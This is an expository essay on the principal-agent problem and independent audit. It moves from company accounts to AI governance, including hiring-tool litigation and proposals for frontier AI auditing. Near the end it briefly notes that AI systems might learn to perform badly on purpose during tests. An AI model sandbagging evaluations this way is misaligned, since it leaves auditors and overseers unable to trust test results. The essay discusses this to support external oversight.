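# The principal-agent problem as the reason for independent audit, and its application to AI governance

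## Delegation, hidden information and what an audit is

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interest when the two want different things and the first knows more than the second. It arises wherever people delegate, as when patients rely on doctors, landlords on tenant farmers, or shareholders on managers. Independent audit is an old answer to this problem. An outsider examines what the better-informed party has claimed or done and reports to those who depend on that party. Researchers and lawmakers now propose audits for the companies that build and use artificial intelligence, often by analogy with the audit of company accounts, but they disagree about how far the analogy holds.

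### An absent owner and a hired manager

Suppose a woman owns a small hotel several hours from her home and hires a manager to run it. She is the principal, the party that delegates a task or resource and depends on how another party handles it. The manager is the agent, the party that acts for her. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. That authority causes the trouble, because the owner can't foresee every burst pipe or cancelled wedding and write each decision into the contract beforehand.

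Their interests only partly overlap. She wants the hotel to make money for years. He wants that too, up to a point, but he also wants reasonable hours, a comfortable office and perhaps a job for his cousin. He can want all this without being dishonest. Adam Smith made the same observation about company directors in 1776, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling quote at the start of their article. Smith wrote that directors, as "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over theirs.

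Conflicting interests would do limited harm if the owner could see everything. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes hidden action, which is what the agent does out of the principal's sight, from hidden information, which is what the agent knows and the principal does not. Hidden action is the problem when the hotel has a poor August and the owner cannot tell whether the manager neglected it or it rained too much. Profit depends partly on his effort and partly on luck, so she cannot infer his conduct from the accounts. Arrow points out that she could if profit depended on effort alone. Hidden information is the problem if the manager cuts the room rates in June. The owner can look up the new rates, but only he has read the booking enquiries, so she cannot tell whether the cut was shrewd or merely an easy way to fill rooms. A camera in the lobby might help her detect neglect,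 but it would not show her what he learned from the enquiries.

Textbooks often use the insurance terms "moral hazard" and "adverse selection" for the two problems, though Arrow thought the terms apply only to special cases.

Jensen and Meckling divide the total cost of the problem, which they call agency costs, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the owner spends on watching and restraining the manager, through surprise visits, spending limits or an accountant. Bonding costs are what the manager spends on guarantees, such as a deposit that he forfeits if cash goes missing. The residual loss is what the owner still loses, despite this spending, from decisions that go against the owner's interest. Jensen and Meckling also show who bears these costs and why a manager might want an auditor as much as an owner does.

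Their definition requires a contract. Arrow's is wider and covers any case in which one person chooses an action that affects somebody else who cannot fully observe it. On that account a careless driver is the agent of the pedestrian he hits, and a polluter is the agent of society. Arrow admitted that this "may seem an odd use of language". It is odd because the hotel owner chose her manager, told him what she wanted and can dismiss him, whereas the pedestrian has no such control over the driver. The choice of definition matters for AI governance because many of the people whom an AI system might harm never hired anybody.

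### The parts of an audit

The hotel owner might ask her manager for a yearly statement and pay an accountant to check it. That arrangement has the three parties of an audit: the manager reports, the owner relies on the report, and the accountant checks it. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the intended user and the practitioner. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, so a manager who hires a consultant purely for his own information is buying advice rather than an audit.

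An audit also has four elements. The first is a claim, such as that the hotel took £400,000 last year. The second is the audit criteria, which are the standards, laws or promises against which the auditor judges the claim. Here they would include a rule on whether a deposit for next summer counts as this year's takings. The third is evidence, such as bank records and booking logs, and the fourth is the conclusion the auditor reports. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, published in Malaysia by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), is the international standard for checks on matters other than past financial results. It has the same structure under more formal names, and it also covers work in which nobody has made a claim beforehand and the auditor measures the subject directly against the criteria. Accountants call all such work "assurance" and tend to keep the word "audit" for financial statements,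 while writers on AI mostly use "audit" for all of it.

Criteria matter more in an audit than a newcomer might expect. An accountant can't check the claim that "the hotel is well run" until somebody specifies what running it well consists of. ICAEW's guidance lists five qualities of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The choice of criteria also depends on who will read the report. According to ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, an auditor who doesn't know the readers individually should take the work only if a typical reader is identifiable, such as "investors", because otherwise the auditor may not be able to tell whether the criteria are suitable. Identifying a typical reader is harder for an audit of a technology that affects almost everyone than for a report to one hotel owner.

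The international standard distinguishes two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. An auditor who gives "reasonable assurance" has cut the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion on the claim. An auditor who gives "limited assurance" does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement, roughly an error big enough to matter to the reader. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they passed an audit even though one auditor checked much more thoroughly than the other.

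*Auditing the Auditors* (Gunther and Moore, 2002), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, offers a practical measure of independence, which is how likely the auditor is to report a breach of the contract between principal and agent. It treats competence separately, since an honest auditor who cannot recognise a problem is also of little use. An independent audit is an examination of an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria, by a party outside its control, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation being examined is the auditee.

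### Activities that resemble an audit

The AI literature uses "audit" inconsistently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) counts developers' tests of their own models as audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for anything broader, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) warns that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify unless the term has a shared meaning. Four related activities are worth distinguishing from independent audit, whatever other sources call them.

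Internal audit comes closest to independent audit. A unit inside the company checks the company's controls and reports to the board of directors rather than to the senior managers whose work it examines, which gives it some distance from management. Because they work at the company, internal auditors gather information more cheaply but are also more likely to collude with managers, according to research by Kofman and Lawarrée that Gunther and Moore cite. Outsiders also seldom see the results. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note this about internal audits at AI companies in *Can AI be Auditable?*

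Government inspectors, unlike internal auditors, come from outside the company, but they act for the state under legal powers, and their findings can lead directly to an order or a fine. An auditor's conclusion takes effect only if someone else acts on it. Verma and colleagues describe China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which provide for inspections by the authorities. They also describe an arrangement that combines features of both inspection and audit. Under the European Union's AI Act, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies are separate from both the company and the ministry, but the law specifies what happens if a system fails.

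An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. It might be a fixed set of exam-style questions, or a "red-teaming" exercise in which people try to make the model misbehave. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes an audit from an evaluation, which is a test run on a model during the audit. A developer might claim that its chatbot refuses requests for help with cyberattacks, and a test might find refusals in 98 per cent of cases. An auditor would still want to know whether the company tested the version it released, who chose the requests, and whether 98 per cent meets any standard the company has signed up to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover organisations as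 well as models, but it also treats a test of a model as insufficient on its own to settle a company's claims about safety.

Social scientists also use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In the best-known example, which Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback. The employers made no claim, gave no consent and opened no files. This is a strength of the method, because employers could not prepare for the test, but it also meant that the researchers could measure only a pattern in the outcomes and could not see how any one employer had reached its decision. Researchers have since tested AI systems from the outside in a similar way.

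### A hiring tool, the employer and the applicant

The roles in the AI debate are also easiest to see in hiring. Workday, a software company, sells employers a platform that collects and screens job applications. In AI policy terms, Workday is a developer, an organisation that trains an AI model or builds a system from one. An employer that screens applicants with the platform is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or decisions. A rejected applicant is an outsider, someone the system may harm but who has no contract with either company. A Colorado law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also distinguishes developers from deployers. It gives developers duties towards deployers from 1 January 2027 and covers decisions about employment.

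One company can fill both roles, and chatbot makers usually do. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the state of the art, while each law sets its own threshold.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. According to his complaint, he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed on the ground that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting candidates, which used to be theirs (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Chang (2026) reports in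 *Algorithm as Agent* that the case has since become a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, and that Workday disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications for the period in question. In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. These rulings determine which claims may proceed, not whether the software discriminates.

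At the hearing before the 2024 order, Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that sells a tool it knows will screen out every graduate of historically Black colleges, to employers who do not know this. The employers are principals with a hidden-information problem of the kind Arrow described. They can see whom the tool recommends, but not the rule behind the recommendations. Chang describes real employers as being in much the same position, because they cannot inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run. Employers can still check the tool's outputs, override a decision or end the contract.

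"Agent" has a narrower meaning in that case than in economics. In American common law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, so Chang has to argue that an employer's right to control its vendor is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Economists still count the relationship as agency when control is weak, and weak control is why they study it. In both senses the agent here is the company Workday, not an "AI agent", which is software that carries out tasks on its own.

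The applicant is in a weaker position than the employer. He sees a rejection email, but has no contract to end and no record of how the tool treated anyone else. If Workday hired an auditor to check a claim that its tool treats older and younger applicants alike, and sent the report to its customers, the three parties to the audit would be Workday, the auditor and the customers. The applicant would not be a party to it.

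People who accept the argument so far still disagree about what to do about AI. Some think the case for company audit applies largely unchanged, because developers know far more about their systems than the customers, investors and insurers who rely on them, and a trusted outsider can narrow the gap. Brundage and colleagues argue this, though they want audits to complement regulation, not replace it. Others start from the applicant. They argue that if the public bears the harm, then the public is the principal, and an auditor who answers to the company or its customers is working for the wrong party. Sceptics doubt that audits control much. Mökander cites Michael Power's description of financial audit as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. A comforting report on a faulty hiring tool could leave the applicant worse off than no report.

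Much of this disagreement comes down to three questions that can be examined separately. The first is how likely an auditor is to report a bad result if Workday is paying for the audit. The second is whether anybody can verify the claims that matter when the system is hard to interpret and its developer may change it a week after the auditor leaves. The third is how much of principal-agent theory applies once the employer hands the hiring to an AI agent, since the theory concerns people like the hotel manager, who want things, know what they are hiding and worry about losing their jobs.

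## The case for audit in companies: owners and managers both gain

Jensen and Meckling argued that a manager who wants other people's money has his own reason to ask for an audit. Investors will pay him less for a share of the company if they expect him to waste some of their money, so he loses money when they have little reason to trust him.

### Why the manager bears the cost

Suppose a man owns all of the company he runs. He cares about money, but also about the comforts of the job, such as thick carpets or the chance to buy supplies from friends. Every dollar the company spends on carpets comes out of his own pocket, so he stops buying when another dollar of carpet is worth less than a dollar to him. If he then sells 5 per cent of the shares, a dollar of carpet costs him only 95 cents, so he buys a little more. The smaller his stake becomes, the more he spends on himself and the more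 reason the other shareholders have to watch him.

Jensen and Meckling prove that the original owner bears the whole of this loss, as long as the new shareholders see it coming. Let α be the fraction of the shares he keeps, and V the value of the company once he behaves as a part-owner would. Buyers who predict his behaviour correctly will pay (1 − α)V for their shares, which is what those shares are worth. He still holds shares worth αV, so the cash from the sale and his remaining shares together come to V. If the company was worth more than V under a single owner, his wealth falls by the whole difference.

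Suppose the owner of a furniture company worth $1 million sells 60 per cent of it and stays on as manager. He would like to refit his office, which would cost the company $100,000 and add nothing to sales. The refit is worth only $70,000 to him, so he wouldn't do it as sole owner. With 40 per cent of the shares, he bears only $40,000 of the cost, so he does. The buyers foresee this and pay $60,000 less for their shares. He gets an office worth $70,000 to him but loses $40,000 on the shares he kept and $60,000 on the shares he sold, which leaves him $30,000 worse off than if he could have convinced the buyers that he would leave the office alone.

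A promise alone won't persuade the buyers, because they know the refit will still be worth it to him once he has their money. An audit that prevents the refit would make the promise believable. Suppose the audit costs $10,000. That lowers the company's value too, so he bears the full amount, $4,000 through his own shares and $6,000 through the lower price the buyers pay. He is still $20,000 better off than with no audit.

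| | Buyers pay for 60% | His 40% is worth | Refit is worth to him | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refit, and buyers believe it | $600,000 | $400,000 | – | $1,000,000 |
| Refit, which buyers foresee | $540,000 | $360,000 | $70,000 | $970,000 |
| Audit prevents the refit | $594,000 | $396,000 | – | $990,000 |
| Refit, which buyers do not foresee | $600,000 | $360,000 | $70,000 | $1,030,000 |

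An audit is worth buying only if it costs less than the loss it prevents. If this one cost $35,000, he would do better to skip it, refit the office and accept the lower price. The $30,000 would then be a residual loss. An imperfect audit can still be worth buying. If it stopped the refit only half the time, it would save him $15,000 on average, which is more than its $10,000 cost, provided the buyers know how often it works and price the shares accordingly.

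In this model, nobody's wealth depends on whether the shareholders or the manager pay for the checking, but it matters that somebody does it cheaply. Jensen and Meckling point out that the manager already collects most of the figures investors want, because he needs them to run the business. He therefore gains by agreeing in advance to publish accounts and to have an independent auditor testify to their accuracy. They class this as a bonding cost.

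The same reasoning applies to lenders, though here the temptation is to take too much risk. Suppose a company borrows money and promises to repay $80,000. It can choose a safe project that returns $100,000 for certain, or a risky one that is equally likely to return $180,000 or nothing. The risky project is worse, since its average return is $90,000. But the owner keeps whatever is left after repaying the loan and loses nothing more if the project fails, so he gets $50,000 on average from the risky project and only $20,000 from the safe one. A lender who foresees this will expect to get back $40,000 on average and, leaving interest aside, will lend no more than that. The loan and the owner's expected return then total $90,000, compared with $100,000 if the lender could trust him to choose the safe project. He should therefore be willing to spend up to $10,000 on a guarantee that he will choose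 it. In practice, lenders write conditions into the loan, such as a limit on further borrowing or a minimum level of working capital, and many of these conditions refer to figures in the accounts.

This argument assumes that buyers and lenders guess right on average. If they don't, as in the last row of the table, the manager comes out $30,000 ahead and the buyers have paid $600,000 for shares worth $540,000. The proof also covers only a single sale, because Jensen and Meckling set aside what happens over several periods. If the manager thinks of a new indulgence a year after the sale, buyers can no longer lower the price to account for it, and the other shareholders bear 60 per cent of the cost. He has less reason to do this if he will want to sell more shares later.

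### How the threat of an audit works

The audit prevents the office refit by deterring the manager, who expects to suffer if he goes ahead and hides it, perhaps by recording the carpets as factory repairs. This works only if the harm he expects outweighs what he would gain from the refit.

Let g be what he gains by misreporting, p the probability that an auditor examines the item, d the probability that an auditor who examines it detects the misreporting, and F the fine, which can include a lost job or a damaged reputation. If he keeps the gain even when caught, his expected profit from misreporting is g − p × d × F. A manager who cares only about the average outcome will report honestly when

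p × d × F ≥ g.

In the furniture company, once the shares are sold, the manager gains $30,000 from the refit: $70,000 of comfort minus his $40,000 share of the cost. Suppose the auditor checks office spending one year in two and, when checking, spots a false entry six times in ten. The chance of catching him, p × d, is then 0.3, so the fine must be at least $100,000 to deter him. If he also has to hand back the $30,000 when caught, a fine of $70,000 is enough.

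The three terms can substitute for one another, within limits. Auditing every year instead of every second year would halve the necessary fine. But a manager can't pay more than he has, so beyond some point a larger fine adds no deterrence, and the auditor has to look more often or more skilfully. Frequent audits don't help much if they rarely detect anything. With an audit every year and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to be $300,000. The condition applies only to deliberate misreporting. A manager can't be deterred from an honest mistake he doesn't know he is making, but an audit can still find it.

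Checking costs money, so the parties have to decide how much of it to do. Robert Townsend gave an influential answer in a 1979 article on what economists now call costly state verification. In his model, one party sees how a venture turned out, and the other must pay for a check to find out. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis 2010) describes the result as an audit that takes place when a firm defaults on its loan.

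Suppose an investor puts $60,000 into a venture that is equally likely to take in $40,000, $80,000, $120,000 or $160,000, and only the manager sees which. The investor can check the takings for $10,000. If he never checked, the manager would always report $40,000. If he checked every report, he would learn the truth but spend $10,000 each time. An ordinary loan works better. The manager either repays $70,000 without a check or says he can't, and then the investor pays for a check and takes whatever the venture took in. The investor gets $70,000 three times in four and $30,000 after the cost of the check one time in four, which averages $60,000, the amount he put in. Checking costs him $2,500 on average instead of $10,000.

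The borrower has no reason to lie. He owes $70,000 whether he reports $160,000 or $80,000. Only a report of $40,000 would lower his repayment, and that report triggers a check. Townsend also found that random checks can do better. If the investor seizes all the takings after a false report, he needs to check only three in four reports of $40,000. The most tempted borrower is the one with $80,000, who keeps $10,000 if he is honest and has a one-in-four chance of keeping $40,000 if he lies, which is also worth $10,000 on average.

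If the contract works, every borrower who reports $40,000 is telling the truth, so once the report arrives the investor would rather skip the check and save the $10,000. When borrowers realise this, they start lying. The investor therefore has to commit to the check beforehand, and a contract or law that requires the audit is one way to do so. Ordinary company audits combine these ideas. They happen every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but the accountant examines a selection of transactions and looks hardest where a misstatement seems most likely.

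### Audits before the law required them

If managers gain from audits, some should have arranged them before any government required it. Watts and Zimmerman (1983) checked this against the historical record in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*. English merchant guilds had their members audit the officers' accounts centuries before any general company law existed, and the early trading companies had similar arrangements.

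Parliament first required companies in general to be audited in the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844. Companies registered under the Act had to appoint auditors and present a balance sheet to their shareholders. The auditor did not have to be an accountant, and was often just one of the shareholders. In 1856 Parliament dropped the requirement and put rules for an audit into a set of model articles, which a company could adopt or replace with its own. Parliament did not require audits for companies in general again until 1900, but many companies kept appointing auditors in the meantime.

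This order of events is hard to reconcile with the view that audits exist only because the state requires them. It is weaker evidence about why people chose to have audits, since a guild might have audited its treasurer out of custom, or because it had once had a bad treasurer. The evidence also comes mostly from Britain and America. Evans (2003), in *Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany before 1931*, uses agency theory as a loose framework for German history and finds that auditing developed distinctively enough there to need its own account.

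A sharper test is which companies choose an audit when none has to. Chow (1982) studied this in 165 American firms from 1926, before securities regulation required audits. *Voluntary Audits* (Hay and Davis, 2000) summarises his predictions and results. Chow expected more audits among firms with more debt, because their shareholders have more to gain at the lenders' expense, and among firms whose loan conditions referred to accounting figures. He also expected more audits among large firms, because the sums at risk grow faster than the cost of an audit. The data supported all three predictions. He had also expected fewer audits where managers owned more of the shares, but could not test this because of problems with the data.

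That gap is unfortunate, because the furniture example depends on the manager's stake. Later studies partly fill it. In *The demand for external auditing*, Tauringana and Clarke (2000) found, in a random sample of 92 small British companies, that audits became less likely as managers owned more of the shares. Debt and turnover were also related to audits in the expected direction, but total assets were not. Hay and Davis also describe research by Ettredge and colleagues on 371 American companies, some of which paid an accountant to review their quarterly figures before release. Those that did tended to have more debt and lower management ownership.

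Some American cities elect their chief executive directly, while in others the council appoints a manager. The chief executive is the council's own agent only when the council makes the appointment. Hay and Davis cite Zimmerman, who found in 1977 that cities with an elected mayor were significantly more likely to go without an audit, and that cities with an appointed manager were more likely to use large national audit firms.

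Some results don't fit agency theory. Bradbury studied which New Zealand companies voluntarily set up audit committees, the board committees that oversee the auditor's work, and found little sign of the pattern the theory predicts. The best-supported finding in this literature, that larger organisations have more audits, is weaker evidence for agency theory than it seems, because every theory of auditing predicts it. Hay and Davis make this point before testing the finding on 380 New Zealand clubs, unions and other societies, which were free to have an audit by a large accounting firm, an audit by an unqualified member, or no audit. The larger societies were more likely to have an audit.

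### Audits and the cost of borrowing

Jensen and Meckling's theory also predicts that investors will charge a company less for capital when they can trust its accounts. Hay and Cordery (2017), in *The Value of Public Sector Audit*, call this "price protection". They report an estimate by Elliott, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, that a company without an audit might pay 1 to 3 per cent more for its capital, but add that research points to a smaller effect.

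Most of that research looks at private companies in the United States, which usually need no audit and borrow from banks. *The Value of Auditor Assurance* (Blackwell, Noland and Winters, 1998) studied revolving loans to small private firms, which the borrower can draw on and repay as needed. It found that audited firms paid lower interest rates, after allowing for the firm's risk and the loan's terms, and that the benefit shrank as firms got larger. Minnis puts the reduction at a quarter of a percentage point.

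Minnis's own study is much larger, covering 26,005 yearly accounts from 12,802 firms. He obtained the confidential data from Sageworks, a company that collects private firms' accounts from accountants and banks. Auditors had examined a little under a quarter of the accounts. Firms choose whether to have an audit, and a capable manager might both want one and get low interest rates because of his ability, which could be mistaken for an effect of the audit. To separate the two effects, Minnis used the share of firms with audits in each state. He argued that state rules on accountants' licences and business taxes make audits more or less common without directly changing what banks charge.

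With this method, an audit lowered the interest rate by 64 basis points. The average firm in the analysis owed about $3.6 million, so it would save roughly $23,000 a year. Minnis estimates that auditing such a firm would cost $15,000 to $25,000, so it would come close to breaking even. That would explain why so many firms decline audits, particularly as the unaudited firms were on average about a third the size of the audited ones and presumably had less debt on which to save. When Minnis compared only firms of similar size in the same industry and year, the reduction fell to 42 basis points.

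He also found that interest rates followed the figures in audited accounts more closely than those in unaudited ones, which suggests that banks took the audited figures more seriously. They had reason to, since this year's results explained about 29 per cent of the variation in next year's cash flow among audited firms and about 20 per cent among the rest. The difference was greatest for accruals, the entries that depend on a manager's estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills.

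Cassar (2011), in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, raised several doubts about a revised version of the study, in which the reduction was 69 basis points. The proportion of firms with audits ranged from 8.1 per cent in one state to 38.5 per cent in another, and licensing rules seemed unlikely to explain so wide a range. If it partly reflected the local economy or local banking, Minnis's method would not isolate the effect of audits. The data also lacked details of the individual loans, such as whether the borrower had put up collateral. In a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses, Cassar found that a few of these missing details helped considerably to explain interest rates, and that audited firms did not pay significantly lower rates once he allowed for firm size.

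Another of his objections is that Minnis calculated interest rates, dividing the interest a firm paid by the debt it reported, instead of observing them directly. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 in interest and reports $1 million of debt, a rate of 6 per cent. If an auditor then finds another $100,000 of debt that the firm had left out, the calculated rate drops to about 5.5 per cent, although no bank has changed its terms. An audit can also find unreported interest, which would raise the calculated rate, so it is hard to know the size or even the direction of the error.

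Other studies are divided. According to Cassar, Allee and Yohn found no link between audits and the cost of debt in a representative sample of 1,481 American private firms. Kim and colleagues found a link among Korean firms, and also followed 840 firms that changed whether they had an audit. Borrowing costs fell significantly for those that went from having no audit to having one. This is perhaps the most persuasive result, because comparing a firm with its own past removes any differences between firms that stay fixed over time. However, a firm may hire an auditor in the same year that its prospects improve, which could also lower its borrowing costs. Audits seem likely to save many borrowers a modest amount, but the evidence is too mixed to choose confidently between estimates of 30 and 64 basis points.

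### Signalling and insurance

If audited firms do borrow more cheaply, the reason might be that choosing an audit works as a signal, rather than that auditors restrain managers. *The Value of Public Audit*, an earlier report on the New Zealand public sector, explains this with the example of managers who know their business is good but can't expect investors to take their word for it. If an audit is more attractive to a good company than to a bad one, investors can learn something from a company's decision to have one, even before they read the accounts.

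In Jensen and Meckling's account the audit makes the manager behave better, whereas in the signalling account he may behave as he would have anyway, and the audit reveals what sort of manager he is. Minnis's results count against pure signalling, though they don't rule out a mixture of the two, because a bank that cared only about the decision to hire an auditor would have no reason to give the audited figures more attention.

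A bank can also be wrong to assume that a firm without an audit has something to hide. Dharan's *Auditing As A Signal in Small Business Lending* models a small firm that can pay for an audit to show a bank how risky it is. The audit is worth its price only if the firm has enough debt relative to its own capital, and the threshold is higher for smaller firms. Some small firms therefore go without an audit even though they are safe borrowers, and they may pay more interest or fail to get a loan as a result.

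According to the insurance explanation, part of what investors pay for in an audit is a claim on the auditor's wealth. If a company collapses and its accounts turn out to be wrong, they may have nobody else worth suing. On this view, the quality of the checking matters less than the size of the audit firm. The best evidence comes from the bankruptcy of Laventhol and Horwath, a large American audit firm. Hay and Davis cite two studies which found that its clients' share prices suffered when the bankruptcy became public. The bankruptcy didn't change the clients' factories or products, but it left their shareholders with little hope of recovering much from the auditor. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because investors might also have begun to wonder how well a failing firm had done its audits.

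Other evidence points away from insurance. In Hay and Davis's study, the societies' choices fitted monitoring and signalling but not insurance. Fortin and Pittman (2007), in *The role of auditor choice in debt pricing in private firms*, looked at bonds issued by private companies and found that having one of the four largest audit firms made no difference to the interest rate or the credit rating. Bondholders who saw an audit as insurance should have accepted lower interest from companies that used these firms, which have the most money to pay claims. But bondholders who thought that large firms did better audits should have accepted lower interest too, so the result counts against theories about information as much as against insurance. Every company in the study had a rating from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's, and perhaps investors relied on those. The study also compares only companies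 that had auditors, so it provides no evidence about companies without one.

The three explanations are compatible, since a single audit can provide monitoring, signalling and insurance. Insurance seems the least important of the three, except where investors readily sue. Monitoring and signalling are harder to distinguish using the evidence, because both explanations predict that managers will pay for audits voluntarily and that lenders will reward them for it.

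If owners and managers both gain from audits, it is unclear why the law should require them. *Demand for Voluntary Audit* (2015), an overview of the research, says that the few existing studies suggest regulators need not intervene, though some people defend compulsory audits as protection against market failure. Jensen and Meckling's model shows where such a failure might arise. A manager has reason to buy as much auditing as will raise the price investors pay him, but no such reason to buy auditing that would benefit people who don't invest.

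### What the argument needs

The furniture company's audit leaves its manager better off only because certain conditions hold. The four most important are a principal who can act on the report, agreed criteria, evidence that an outsider can observe, and an honest auditor.

Before the sale, buyers of the shares can offer less, which gives the manager his reason to want an audit. After the sale, they or a court must be able to penalize him for a bad report. Otherwise F in the deterrence condition is zero, and no amount of checking will deter him. In Jensen and Meckling's model the outside shares carry no votes, so the buyers' power comes from the price and whatever rights the contract gives them. Someone who neither sets a price nor holds a contract, like Arrow's pedestrian, has neither kind of power.

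Shareholders and the manager also need to agree beforehand on a rule for whether a $100,000 office counts as an indulgence or a sensible way to impress customers. The manager needs this rule as much as the shareholders do. Jensen and Meckling note that shareholders with an open-ended right to monitor would monitor more than suits him, and that he might refuse any monitoring if he could not limit it clearly enough in the contract.

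Jensen and Meckling illustrate the conflict with perks such as carpets, which are recorded in invoices, but they think the most important conflict is probably over effort. A manager with a small stake in the company may stop looking for profitable new ventures because they are tiring to set up and worrying to run. No document records the ventures he didn't pursue, so an auditor of the accounts has nothing to examine, and shareholders have to rely on other measures, such as pay that rises with profits.

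Finally, the buyers have to be right to trust the auditor. Suppose the manager hires one who charges the same $10,000 but overlooks the refit, and the buyers believe the report. They pay $594,000 for shares that are worth $534,000. The manager ends up with that money, his own shares worth $356,000 and an office worth $70,000 to him, a total of $1,020,000, compared with $990,000 after an honest audit. So, according to the theory, a manager has good reason to want an audit that investors believe, but he has reason to want a sound one only if investors can tell the difference. Power's criticism of audit as comfort starts from doubts about whether they can. The auditor, whom the company usually pays, also has its own incentives.

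## The case for extending the argument to AI developers and deployers

An AI developer answers to several groups, whereas the furniture company's manager answered only to shareholders. Investors own the developer, a board oversees it, other businesses build products on its models, and those businesses have customers of their own. Supporters of AI audits see the hotel owner's problem in each of these relationships and think an independent audit would help with each.

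### The chain of delegation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a current example of the relationship between investors and managers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is an application to sell shares to the public. Buyers will know what the company discloses, but its managers will also know how the latest safety tests went and how close they came to delaying a release. The managers' interests can also differ from the investors'. A manager might release a product too early to meet a target and leave investors with the losses from a later scandal, or hold back a profitable product for reasons the investors don't share. The company is under considerable pressure to earn, since it discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant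 losses*.

The filing also shows who has the authority to pause a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. An auditor could examine past releases and report how often anyone had used the authority and whether senior managers had then overruled them. Investors who disliked the findings could pay less for the shares.

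The board of directors sits between investors and managers. It can replace the chief executive, but as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, its non-executive members work part-time and depend on executives for information. Executives may tell board members what they want to hear. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them. Schuett treats these reports with caution and doesn't claim that an audit would have changed the outcome. Still, a board with its own source of information could check executives' claims before approving a release or dismissing anyone.

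The principal-agent problem also arises between deployers and developers. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine a news website that buys an AI tool to make its stories more interactive. Readership rises, and the editors check the tool's polls less carefully. The tool then adds a poll to a story about a woman's death, asking readers how they think she died. The vendor had known that its tool favoured controversial polls. It had banned some offensive words but never re-tested the system, and it told the website nothing. It also had a reason to leave the polls alone, because they were very effective at raising engagement, which was what it was selling. With an auditor's report on the tool, the website could have demanded a proper fix, switched off the polls or bought a different product.

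Something similar happened in 2023, when Microsoft's news service ran a poll generated by Microsoft beside a *Guardian* story about a woman's death. The *Guardian* complained of damage to its reputation, and Microsoft switched off such polls for all news articles. The case is a better example of the harm than of a vendor hiding a flaw from a buyer, because the *Guardian* had only supplied the story.

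At the bottom of the chain, customers depend on deployers. In another of Farley and Lansang's examples, an insurance agency promises "the fairest rates possible" from its AI pricing system. Customers in some parts of town pay too much because the system relies on old data from when many young drivers lived there. Each customer sees only his own premium. The agency wants profitable premiums, and an error that overcharges people costs it little unless they leave. An auditor can send the system made-up applications from different neighbourhoods, spot the pattern and trace it to the old data. Customers could use the report to complain or to change insurer.

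A deployer is therefore both a principal and an agent. The news website depends on its vendor, and its readers depend on the website. An audit of the vendor might uncover the fault in the polls, but it wouldn't reveal that the editors were checking them less closely than before. An audit of the website might uncover the weaker checking but wouldn't reveal the fault. Brundage and colleagues cover only developers, but they say that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Farley and Lansang want audits to cover the data, the model and its deployment, which in practice can mean examining two or more companies.

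### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues think a simpler remedy, making developers publish what they know, would help but would leave much of the problem in place. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit would cover the whole company and risks ranging from deliberate misuse and theft of a model to unintended behaviour and users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

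Some of the information an outsider would need is dangerous to publish. A developer that explained in detail how its model might help somebody make a biological weapon, and how its safeguards prevent this, would help people get around those safeguards. A developer may also use its most capable system only inside the company, where the public can't test it. Even harmless documents can mislead a reader who doesn't know the conditions of a test, or whether the company left out bad results. Brundage and colleagues expect publication to reveal less over time, as systems become more complex and perhaps learn to perform badly on purpose during tests.

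An auditor can read a company's confidential material, judge it and publish a conclusion. Companies already give accountants access to bank records they would never publish. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor is more reliable.

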